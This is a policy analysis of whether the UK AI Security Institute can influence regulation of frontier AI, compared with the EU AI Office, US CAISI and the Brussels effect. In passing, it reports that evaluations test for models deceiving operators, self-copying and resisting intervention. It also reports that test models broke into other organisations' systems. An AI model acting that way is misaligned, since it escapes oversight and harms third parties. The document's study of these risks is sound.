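# Can a national AI safety institute influence regulation without a large home market? The UK institute and its use to other states

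## The UK institute and the question it raises

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release, and studies the risks they pose. The government created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI has no power to order developers to do anything, and those whose models it tests give it access voluntarily.

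The institute nonetheless aims to have influence well beyond the United Kingdom. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it works with developers and other governments to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking. Ministers share these aims. In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. These are ambitious aims for a body with no legal force in a country where very few of the companies concerned are based.

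### What there is to test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means one system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, whereas older AI systems mostly did a single job. Because the technology keeps improving, a model that was at the frontier when AISI opened no longer is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested shortly before its release in September 2026, is a recent example.

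Few companies build such models, and most of them are American or Chinese, as LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* noted in October 2026. Britain's closest exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Almost every other government is therefore in the same position as Britain's. Its hospitals, banks and criminals use systems from companies under another country's law, and it has to judge those systems from outside.

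The usual way to judge them is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that first housed AISI, set out the planned tests in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Some would test whether a model makes it easier to mount a cyberattack, build a chemical or biological weapon, or run a disinformation campaign. Others would test for harm to society, such as biased outputs, manipulation or damage to trust in institutions, partly by studying how people use a model after its release. A third group would test whether the developer's safeguards hold under attack. The last would test for abilities that could lead to people losing control of a system, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself, or adapting when someone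 tries to intervene.

Testers choose a task that stands in for the harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, have the model attempt it many times because its answers vary, and score the attempts. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not know how to get the best out of it. DSIT called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and put it on the institute's research list from the start. Accordingly, DSIT said that AISI would not designate any system "safe" or take responsibility for any decision to release one.

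DSIT gave several reasons for a government to test AI itself, even though developers already test their own products. Companies' tests followed no common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results. A public body also has no product to sell. Tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments hold.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before a model is released. The developer can still fix what the testers find, and the government gets some warning of what is coming. But the outside body depends most on the developer at this stage, because nobody else has the model yet. Open-weight models are easier to test because their developers publish the parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can run the model without asking. The AI Security Institute found that two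 leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government with good testers but no access from developers could therefore still learn roughly what frontier models could do half a year ago, at least on cyber tasks, but it would need a developer's cooperation to test today's closed frontier models.

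### From task force to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is a slightly older term for a general-purpose model). Rishi Sunak's government set it up in April 2023, modelled on the country's Covid-19 vaccine unit. A month later, Sunak met the heads of three developers in Downing Street, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. No other country had reached such an agreement with the leading developers.

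In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models, but his officials had yet to work out what that meant. They first asked for the weights, which are the bulk of a model's parameters and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused because if one government got them, others would ask too. The officials then found that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and they dropped the request. TIME reported that they privately conceded it had been a mistake to ask. The companies did agree to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves, since researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. Officials came to believe that keeping the developers friendly mattered more than pressing them.

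Later in 2023 the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed that the companies and public bodies involved are jointly responsible for a system's safety, from early development through to use. They also agreed to share evaluation results, where they safely could, with countries in which the models would be deployed, and to support an international report on the state of the science, led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Sunak formed AISI out of the task force at the time of the summit, and it was to provide the report's secretariat. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI by evaluating models, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public.

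The institute's change of name in February 2025, under a Labour government, shifted its emphasis toward security but left most of its work in place. The following month, DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* described a "renewed security focus" and offered £5 million in grants for work on misuse, the protection of critical infrastructure and human oversight of AI systems. Those priorities did not include bias and discrimination, which had been a separate item on the 2023 list. Loss of control clearly remained a concern. When AISI wrote to Burnham in November 2026, its main warning was that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would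 be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute also continued to study how AI models persuade people, a topic from the original list.

Other countries followed with their own institutes. LabourList's opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) describes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and a Chinese network of safety bodies as modelled on the British institute. This may slightly overstate Britain's influence, since the American institute dates from the same time as AISI.

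### Size, money and place in government

AISI no longer belongs to DSIT, although its website still lists it there. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, broke up the department and distributed its functions. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other ministries. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that a minister told the Lords AISI would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In the same debate, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, objected that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier AI models. AISI continued testing, and examined GPT-6 Astra within about two months of the announcement.

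The move puts the institute very close to the head of government, which is useful to a body with no powers of its own. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and he cited their conclusions to a parliamentary committee on the day they published it.

The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes its computing resources as "substantial" but gives no figure.

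AISI's funding is better documented. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that, £240 million in total, to "maintain current operations". The annual budget for those four years was flat and slightly below that of 2025/26, and inflation would have reduced its value further. It was also small by the standards of British public science. The Met Office, the national weather service, was to receive about six times as much over the same four years.

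In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, half as much as the whole four-year allocation. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money would pay for testing new systems and developing technical standards, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed that the sum appeared in the Budget a few days later. The Treasury did not say whether the money covers one year or several, though the same announcement promised an institute for AI economics £23 million "over the next three years" and research on jobs £10 million a year. If spent in a single year, the new money would triple AISI's budget to £180 million. If spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the budget to £100 million a year. For now, £60 million a year is the only annual figure supported by an official document.

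Even that is a lot for a body of this kind. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from the end of November 2026, put the annual budget of the American counterpart at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's. That comparison seems to leave out the new money, since eight times $10 million is close to the £60 million baseline. In September a government spokesperson called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", and the claim about funding holds up at least against the American body.

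The boast came as the government was answering questions in Parliament about a new Financial Times report, recounted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. AISI's budget does not oblige developers to hand over their models.

### Expertise in place of a market

Governments that change how foreign companies behave usually control something those companies want, most often access to customers. The European Union has a law on AI, an AI Office to enforce it, and a market that few developers would want to leave. Britain has much less to withhold. TIME valued the country's AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023 and judged that the government had "minimal jurisdiction" over the most powerful AI companies. It also noted that these companies can put pressure on the government, because they can expand or withdraw an industry that British ministers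 hope will bring growth.

In the Lords debate in July 2026, Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, said that the leading companies would spend about £500 billion on AI that year, and Britain as a country roughly 0.3% of that. Given that gap, he asked whether the government meant to concentrate on an area where Britain had a comparative advantage or keep trying to lead in everything. The minister did not really answer. AISI's testing is the obvious candidate for such an area, because a good team of testers costs very little compared with a frontier model, and the team's findings may be useful to both the developer and other governments.

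Regulatory influence here means causing developers or other governments to adopt a requirement or practice that they would not otherwise have adopted. An institute has not influenced a developer that welcomes free testing and then releases the model exactly as planned, or a foreign government that sets up a similarly named institute for its own reasons. The question is whether expertise can give a mid-sized economy the influence that a large one gets from market access. It matters most to mid-sized economies because they have substantial technical capacity, but their markets make up only a small share of a global developer's revenue.

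## What separates an evaluation body from a regulator

A developer might let the UK institute test a new model and, a few weeks later, give testers from the European Commission the same access. The tests could be almost identical, but the consequences of refusing access would differ, and so would what the UK and the EU could do with the results.

Regulators typically hold five powers. They can demand information from a company, or access to its product. They set requirements, or add detail to those a legislature has set. They judge whether companies comply, they can stop or restrict a product, and they can penalise a company that breaks the rules. Legislatures often grant these powers together, but they don't have to.

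| Power | AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information or access | No, developers volunteer it | No, developers volunteer it | Yes, including access to the model |
| Set requirements | No | No, only voluntary guidelines | In part: the AI Act sets them and the Commission adds detail |
| Judge compliance | No | No | Yes |
| Stop or restrict a product | No | No | Yes, by a request to the provider, with a fine for refusal |
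| Penalise | No | No | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

DSIT wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests.

The American institute started in much the same position. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency that does not regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recorded plans for pre-deployment tests and a voluntary draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models. The institute gained access to models through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute US CAISI and announced that such agreements would remain voluntary and that the centre would be the industry's main contact in the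 federal government for testing. The department also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

### What the European Commission can do to a developer

The EU AI Office is hard to classify because it both evaluates models and enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 88 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the office.

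The rules themselves have applied since August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. Their providers must run evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. An open licence does not exempt such a model, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) pointed out. Independent experts also wrote a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

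The Commission could only encourage compliance for a year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its enforcement powers as an escalating sequence. The sequence usually starts with a request for documents. Under *Article 91* (European Commission), the Commission can request the documents that providers must keep, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

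If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also permits an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office may appoint outside specialists, and the Commission can request access through the interface that ordinary software uses or by other technical means, including source code. AISI's predecessor asked for model weights but did not get them. The EU's power is investigative, however, and the article does not set up a routine test before every release. AISI tries to negotiate such tests.

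An evaluation can lead to demands on the provider. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". That slightly overstates the article, because the provider must withdraw the model itself, and if it declines, the Commission's remedy under these provisions is a fine.

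The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculated that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. He gave a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that refuse information or access, but the consolidated text of July 2026 has no such tier, so withholding a model from evaluators carries the same maximum as breaking the substantive rules. The Commission must show intent or negligence and hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

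The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dated the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gave 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. The requests came after models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). A request does not establish that a company has done anything wrong, and in October the Commission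 was still reviewing the replies.

Older models have more time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, artificialintelligenceact.eu notes.

The office's ability to test models has lagged behind its right to do so. Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Commission was still building secure environments in which to examine the most advanced models itself. AISI was already testing such models, but only with their developers' consent.

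### The safety institute as a type

Araujo and colleagues studied the institutes while most were under a year old, and grouped the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave". They describe all three as technical bodies within government that have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI in general, and no regulatory powers.

The body of the same study instead describes the institutes as all safety-focused, governmental and technical, and lists regulatory powers separately among traits "relatively incompatible" with the model. If lacking regulatory powers is part of the definition, an institute that gains one becomes a different kind of body, but if it is only a common trait, the institute might gain a power to demand information and otherwise carry on as before. The second reading seems more useful, since the study says only that governments have not typically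 granted such powers "so far".

The study identifies three functions of the institutes: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation contributes to all of them. A test of a model's hacking skill is research, its procedure may later become a standard, and its results give governments something specific to discuss with each other and with companies. But the institutes need not all do the same work. Japan's said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on evaluations from abroad.

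The EU office performs many of these functions. It has an AI safety unit, evaluates models, and represents the EU when the institutes meet. Araujo and colleagues still treat it as a separate case, because it regulates the EU's whole AI market and its work on standards feeds directly into a binding law. CFG, a Brussels think tank, goes further in its 2024 brief *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, and says the office is not a safety institute. By CFG's account, the Commission designed the office around the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties later. The brief suggests that the office focus on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new, more scientific body.

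### Why keep testers away from enforcement

The reason given most often for separating evaluation from regulation is candour. A developer that discovers its model can get round one of its safeguards has good reason to tell a tester who might help fix the problem, but also to call its lawyers before telling anyone who can fine it. Such caution is sensible under the EU rules, which allow fines for incomplete or misleading answers. DSIT hoped that AISI would be a "trusted intermediary", partly because competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what developers can tell one another.

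CFG expected the EU office to find it harder to build this kind of trust while also enforcing the law. There is little evidence yet on whether CFG was right. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the office's supervision "very cooperative" before August 2026, but the office could not yet punish anyone then. In September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies. Its own account is weak evidence of how frank they were.

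Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' technical focus also helped them hire people such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models with human feedback, at the American institute and Geoffrey Irving at the British one. They also credit the institutes' small size and freedom from elaborate procedure. CFG compared AISI's predecessor with the EU office. The predecessor published its first progress report 81 days after it was founded, and by then it had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The EU office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch.

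That is a poor result, but enforcement is not clearly the cause. The office grew out of existing Commission structures and had a much wider remit, whereas the British task force was a new body with a prime minister's support. An evaluation body without enforcement powers might have been just as slow if it had used an ordinary civil-service hiring process. The office did later appoint a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

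The argument from speed is stronger because it rests on how law works rather than on guesses about how people will behave. A test that can lead to a fine has to treat companies alike and survive a challenge in court. So Article 92 requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations in implementing acts, a kind of secondary legislation that member states' representatives vote on. AISI can rewrite a test between one model and the next, which is valuable because a test that was difficult in spring may be too easy by autumn.

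Enforcement also changes how findings are used. When an EU evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the office, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. This may be a good way to settle a dispute, but it gives the company a reason to contest every finding and may tempt the office to state its findings as strongly as possible before talks begin. A finding from AISI has no legal consequence, so both sides have less to gain from bargaining over it.

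### What the separation costs

A developer can ignore AISI findings it dislikes, or decline to be tested in the first place. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from 2024 that developers had failed to give AISI the access it sought, though AISI denied the reports. A voluntary system is also likely to miss the companies least interested in cooperating. Many of the companies that received the EU's formal requests about training data had stayed out of its informal talks, and a body without such powers would have had few options left.

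Another drawback is that AISI's evaluations have no pass mark. For Araujo and colleagues, the practical appeal of evaluations is the idea that passing or failing should lead to an action decided in advance, but AISI's evaluations have no such action attached. If AISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack in a third of attempts, a foreign ministry and the developer must each decide whether a third is too many. A regulator can publish its threshold beforehand, and outsiders can then check whether the regulator applied it.

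AISI also depends on the companies it tests. It needs their models, and DSIT planned to bring in company staff on secondment. Araujo and colleagues discuss critics who fear that such closeness will soften oversight, and that a friendly voluntary arrangement will weaken support for real regulation. They respond that institutes should be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, but this works only where another agency has that job. They also concede that a single agency with both the experts and the powers might write better rules.

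The main question is why developers cooperate at all. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute's place in government helps it negotiate access, because companies that refuse risk tougher enforcement later. On that view, AISI has been relying on powers that the government does not use but might acquire. However, some developers told CFG that they worked with AISI because it did the best work. Both explanations can be true, but the developers' account is anecdotal and weaker evidence, since they have good reason to flatter an institute with which they have a good relationship. If developers cooperate mainly because of the threat of regulation, an institute in a country that nobody expects to regulate will find it harder to gain access, however good its staff.

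### The comparison with air crashes

The United States has kept transport accident investigation separate from regulation for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot rewrite a safety rule, ground an aircraft type or fine an airline. In aviation, those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974, partly because it might have to criticise the regulators, who are badly placed to report faults in the rules they enforce.

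The board does, however, hold one of the five powers. It can subpoena witnesses and evidence under its governing statute, chapter 11 of Title 49 of the United States Code. The statute also requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to him, stating whether he will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. It bars the use of the board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, so companies have less to fear from investigators' conclusions.

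AISI began with none of these arrangements. The comparison suggests that an evaluation body can be separate from the enforcer without relying on companies' goodwill. A legislature can require companies to provide information while leaving rules and penalties to another body, and it can protect candour by limiting how others may use the findings. The lack of any duty to cooperate is therefore a weakness of AISI's particular design. The lack of a pass mark is harder to avoid, since the NTSB does not decide which aircraft may fly either.

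The analogy has limits. A crash is public and leaves wreckage, whereas AISI wants to examine a model before anything has gone wrong, when only the developer has it. The board can also send its recommendations to regulators, but Britain set up AISI without a regulator for frontier models. And the board's subpoenas are effective partly because the airlines and manufacturers it investigates do business in the United States and would lose too much by leaving. Most frontier developers would lose much less by leaving Britain.

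## How market size gives a state influence over foreign firms

A developer that leaves Britain gives up whatever it earns there, so the size of those earnings limits what a British law could make it do. Legal scholars have described this limit fairly precisely, mostly by studying the European Union. Their account depends on what counts as influence, which is easiest to grade by its results.

The weakest result is better-informed officials. When AISI tells ministers that a new model can break into a practice network, nobody outside government has yet done anything differently, so this is strictly a precondition for regulatory influence. Influence begins when a developer changes a product, for instance by repairing a safeguard or postponing a release. It is stronger when a method becomes common practice, because developers and other institutes then apply it to models that the original institute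 never saw. It is strongest when another state makes the method a legal requirement, which binds even the firms that dislike it.

These grades measure how far a requirement spreads and how long it is likely to last, not how much good it does. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) points out that the directive had led to little litigation in the EU itself. Every grade above the weakest also requires evidence that the state's own action caused the change.

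### The Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms or governments elsewhere adopt them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules in this way without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. She set five conditions:

- The market is large enough that foreign firms would rather obey than leave.
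- The state has the regulatory capacity to write workable rules and punish those who break them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise firms already comply.
- The rules protect people who cannot easily be moved elsewhere, such as consumers. Investors can take their capital to a laxer country, but a shopper in Lyon stays in Lyon.
- The product is costly to split by region, so that one version for the whole world is cheaper than two.

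The effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, firms apply the EU's rules to customers everywhere, although no other government requires it. In the de jure form, other legislatures copy the rules. The first can lead to the second, because a multinational that already complies has a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, where it would burden local rivals too. Siegmann and Anderljung found that this route is well documented for American regulation but has been demonstrated for only one EU scheme, on environmental management. More often, governments copy a European law because they think it is good, because the EU promotes it in negotiations and standards bodies, or because trade with the EU depends on it.

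The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of both forms. Siegmann and Anderljung cited a finding that 58% of popular websites gave Americans two GDPR rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung break the de facto form down into two business decisions. The firm decides whether to stay in the EU market and, if so, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate one for the EU. Market size mostly determines the first decision. The second depends much more on the cost of keeping two versions, which may be low even when the market is large.

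### An invented example

Suppose a developer has annual sales of $60 billion and a profit margin of 40%, which gives it a profit of $24 billion a year. A country then requires lengthy checks before each release. If the developer delays every release worldwide until the checks are complete, the delay costs it $1.2 billion a year. The table shows two such countries, one with 4% of the developer's sales and the other with 20%. The countries and all the numbers are invented.

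| The developer's choice | Annual cost if the country has 4% of sales | Annual cost if the country has 20% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the country | $0.96 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Delay every release worldwide | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Delay releases in that country only | $0.048 billion, plus the cost of a separate release | $0.24 billion, plus the cost of a separate release |

The small country accounts for $0.96 billion of profit, less than the $1.2 billion cost of a worldwide delay. If the developer could only leave or delay worldwide, it would leave. The large country accounts for $4.8 billion, four times the cost of the delay, so the developer would accept the delay to stay. The profit from a country with 5% of sales would equal the cost of the delay.

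The bottom row assumes that the cost of a delay is proportional to the sales it affects. A local delay then costs very little, and the developer prefers one in the small country as long as running a separate release costs less than about $0.91 billion a year. In the large country the limit is $0.96 billion. A cheap regional release therefore limits the large country's rule to its own market about as effectively as it limits the small country's. The large country still gets the checks it wanted for its own citizens, but people elsewhere don't benefit from them.

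A developer can easily limit its compliance with a rule about release dates to one country by switching a model on later there. This is much harder with a rule about training data, because the developer would have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", a change so early in development that everything built afterwards has to exist twice. They expected rules that would require it to spread furthest. These rules are also the riskiest for a small country, because the developer must either comply everywhere or leave.

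The example understates a small country's influence because it assumes that the developer loses only its average profit margin on each lost sale. Much of the developer's spending goes on research and training, which cost the same whether or not it sells in that country. If it lost 70 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, the small country would be worth $1.68 billion to it, and it would stay and accept the delay. A developer might also stay because it worries that leaving would look bad to customers elsewhere, or that other governments would soon adopt the same rule.

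### Britain's share

The United Kingdom produced about 3.4% of world GDP in 2025, the EU about 18% and the United States about 26%, according to International Monetary Fund estimates at market exchange rates. If the invented developer's sales were split between countries in proportion to GDP, it would earn roughly $0.8 billion of its profit in Britain, $4.3 billion in the EU and $6.2 billion in the United States. Britain could then impose a rule that cost the developer $500 million worldwide, but probably not one that cost it $1.2 billion.

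GDP is only a rough guide to sales. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated the EU's share of the AI market in several ways, with results from 15% to 22%. The lowest came from its share of world GDP in 2021, measured by purchasing power, which gives more weight to poorer countries. Britain's share of a particular firm's sales can be well above its share of GDP. In its 2014 annual report, Google attributed 10% of its revenue to the UK, more than twice the country's share of the world economy. An AI developer with a similar share of sales in Britain would have to take British law more seriously than the GDP figure suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have not regularly published their British revenue, so it is hard to tell whether this applies to them.

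In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) warned that companies might leave Britain if its regulation of frontier models required something they did not already do. They thought a Brussels effect was more likely than a "London Effect". They therefore recommended basing British rules on existing international commitments, EU requirements and what many developers already do. This would keep compliance costs low but also limit Britain's influence, since most firms would be doing what they had planned to do anyway. Such a law could still bind the firms that lag behind and stop the others from dropping their commitments later.

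### The prediction for AI and the record so far

Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions in August 2022, when the AI Act was a draft and ChatGPT had not been released. They expected both forms of the Brussels effect for parts of the Act. The de facto form seemed most likely for what the draft called high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices and some software for managing workers, which made up perhaps 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought this effect might extend to general-purpose models if developers had to change how they trained them to comply. Bans seemed unlikely to spread, because a firm can stop offering a banned product in Europe and continue offering it elsewhere. They expected mainly countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its laws, and thought China was more likely to do so than the American federal government.

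The same year, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* made the more modest forecast that the Act would add to the EU's influence over some online platforms but otherwise shape international regulation only moderately.

Nobody can yet test the main prediction, because firms have had little reason to spread rules that do not yet apply. According to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

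The duties for general-purpose models do apply and clearly reach foreign firms. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice alongside the American companies already mentioned, and Arab48 reported that the Commission's requests for information in August 2026 also went to Chinese companies. Some of these duties are also hard to carry out only for EU customers, since a developer that protects its model from theft protects it for customers everywhere. But the leading developers had promised much of this before the duties applied. Ritchie and colleagues recount that at a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others committed to safety frameworks for their most advanced models, inspired by frameworks that some of them already had. The EU may have made those promises harder to abandon, but it is much less clear that it caused the practices.

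Studies of what companies write give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found the GDPR's vocabulary throughout developers' privacy policies but "only faint traces" of the AI Act. Mistral, a European company, was the only one to cite the Act explicitly. However, companies wouldn't normally describe safety testing in a privacy policy, so the finding is little evidence about the rules that matter most here. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, drew on a sample of almost 3,000 companies worldwide and reported that nearly half of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest group among these. The citations suggest that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, but the piece warned against treating influence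 as impact. A company may cite a law because its lawyers have noticed a risk, without changing anything for customers outside the EU.

There is more direct evidence that firms split their products. In September 2026 Apple released a new AI version of its assistant Siri in Britain but held it back in the EU and China. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* quoted an analyst who blamed a conflict between EU rules and the closed parts of Apple's system, although the exact reasons were not disclosed. If he was right, the EU, with more than five times Britain's GDP, could not get Apple to change the product in time for the September release. EU users had to wait, which is the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

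It has also been rare for other countries to copy the EU's AI Act. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* gave theoretical and empirical reasons to expect only limited EU influence on AI rules elsewhere. Bologa, in *Burying the Brussels Effect*, reported that Switzerland preferred to adjust its existing laws, while Norway was bringing the Act into its own legislation. Norway is weak evidence for the theory because it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) and adopts much of the EU's single-market law by treaty. Canada was one of the countries closest to copying the Act, but its bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

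Even governments that copy EU rules may later retreat from them. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* described how Britain, Japan and South Korea passed rules resembling the EU's competition law for large digital platforms and then narrowed them. Kamath and Teevan (2025) argue that the Brussels effect is evolving rather than dead, as countries such as India, Brazil and Japan develop digital rules of their own.

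Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the theory may have been a poor fit for AI from the start. The GDPR dealt with privacy, on which Europe already had decades of law. Regulators know much less about the risks of AI, and the Act leaves many of its provisions open. Crum expects governments to watch one another's results and borrow selectively, with the EU as one participant among several. In August 2025 he wrote that it was too early for an empirical verdict. The evidence since then has mostly favoured the sceptics, though the postponed duties could still change that.

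### Apple's encryption

Britain has tried to change the behaviour of large American technology companies before, with very different results. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer stores in Apple's cloud so that even Apple cannot read it. The Washington Post reported in February that the order covered users worldwide. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gave the government an explicit legal power to make the order, and officials had experience using it.

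Apple responded two weeks after the report by ending the setting for new customers in Britain and saying that existing British users would eventually have to turn it off. Customers elsewhere kept it. Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

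The American government then intervened, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data.

The worldwide demand failed largely because Apple could easily split its product. The company could switch the setting off for British accounts without rebuilding anything or leaving the country. This option falls between the rows of the table. Creating a worldwide way into encrypted data would have undermined a promise Apple makes to every customer. Britain changed the product only at home, where its own residents were left with weaker protection. Pressure from Washington probably mattered too, though it is not among Bradford's five conditions. A mid-sized state may face the government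 of the company's home country as well as the company.

### Microsoft and Activision

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did much better against Microsoft. In April 2023 it blocked the company's $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the American publisher of the *Call of Duty* games. It feared that Microsoft would dominate cloud gaming, in which players stream games from a distant server. The European Commission approved the purchase in May after Microsoft promised to license Activision's games to rival streaming services for ten years, and in July an American judge refused to halt it, which left the CMA as the main obstacle.

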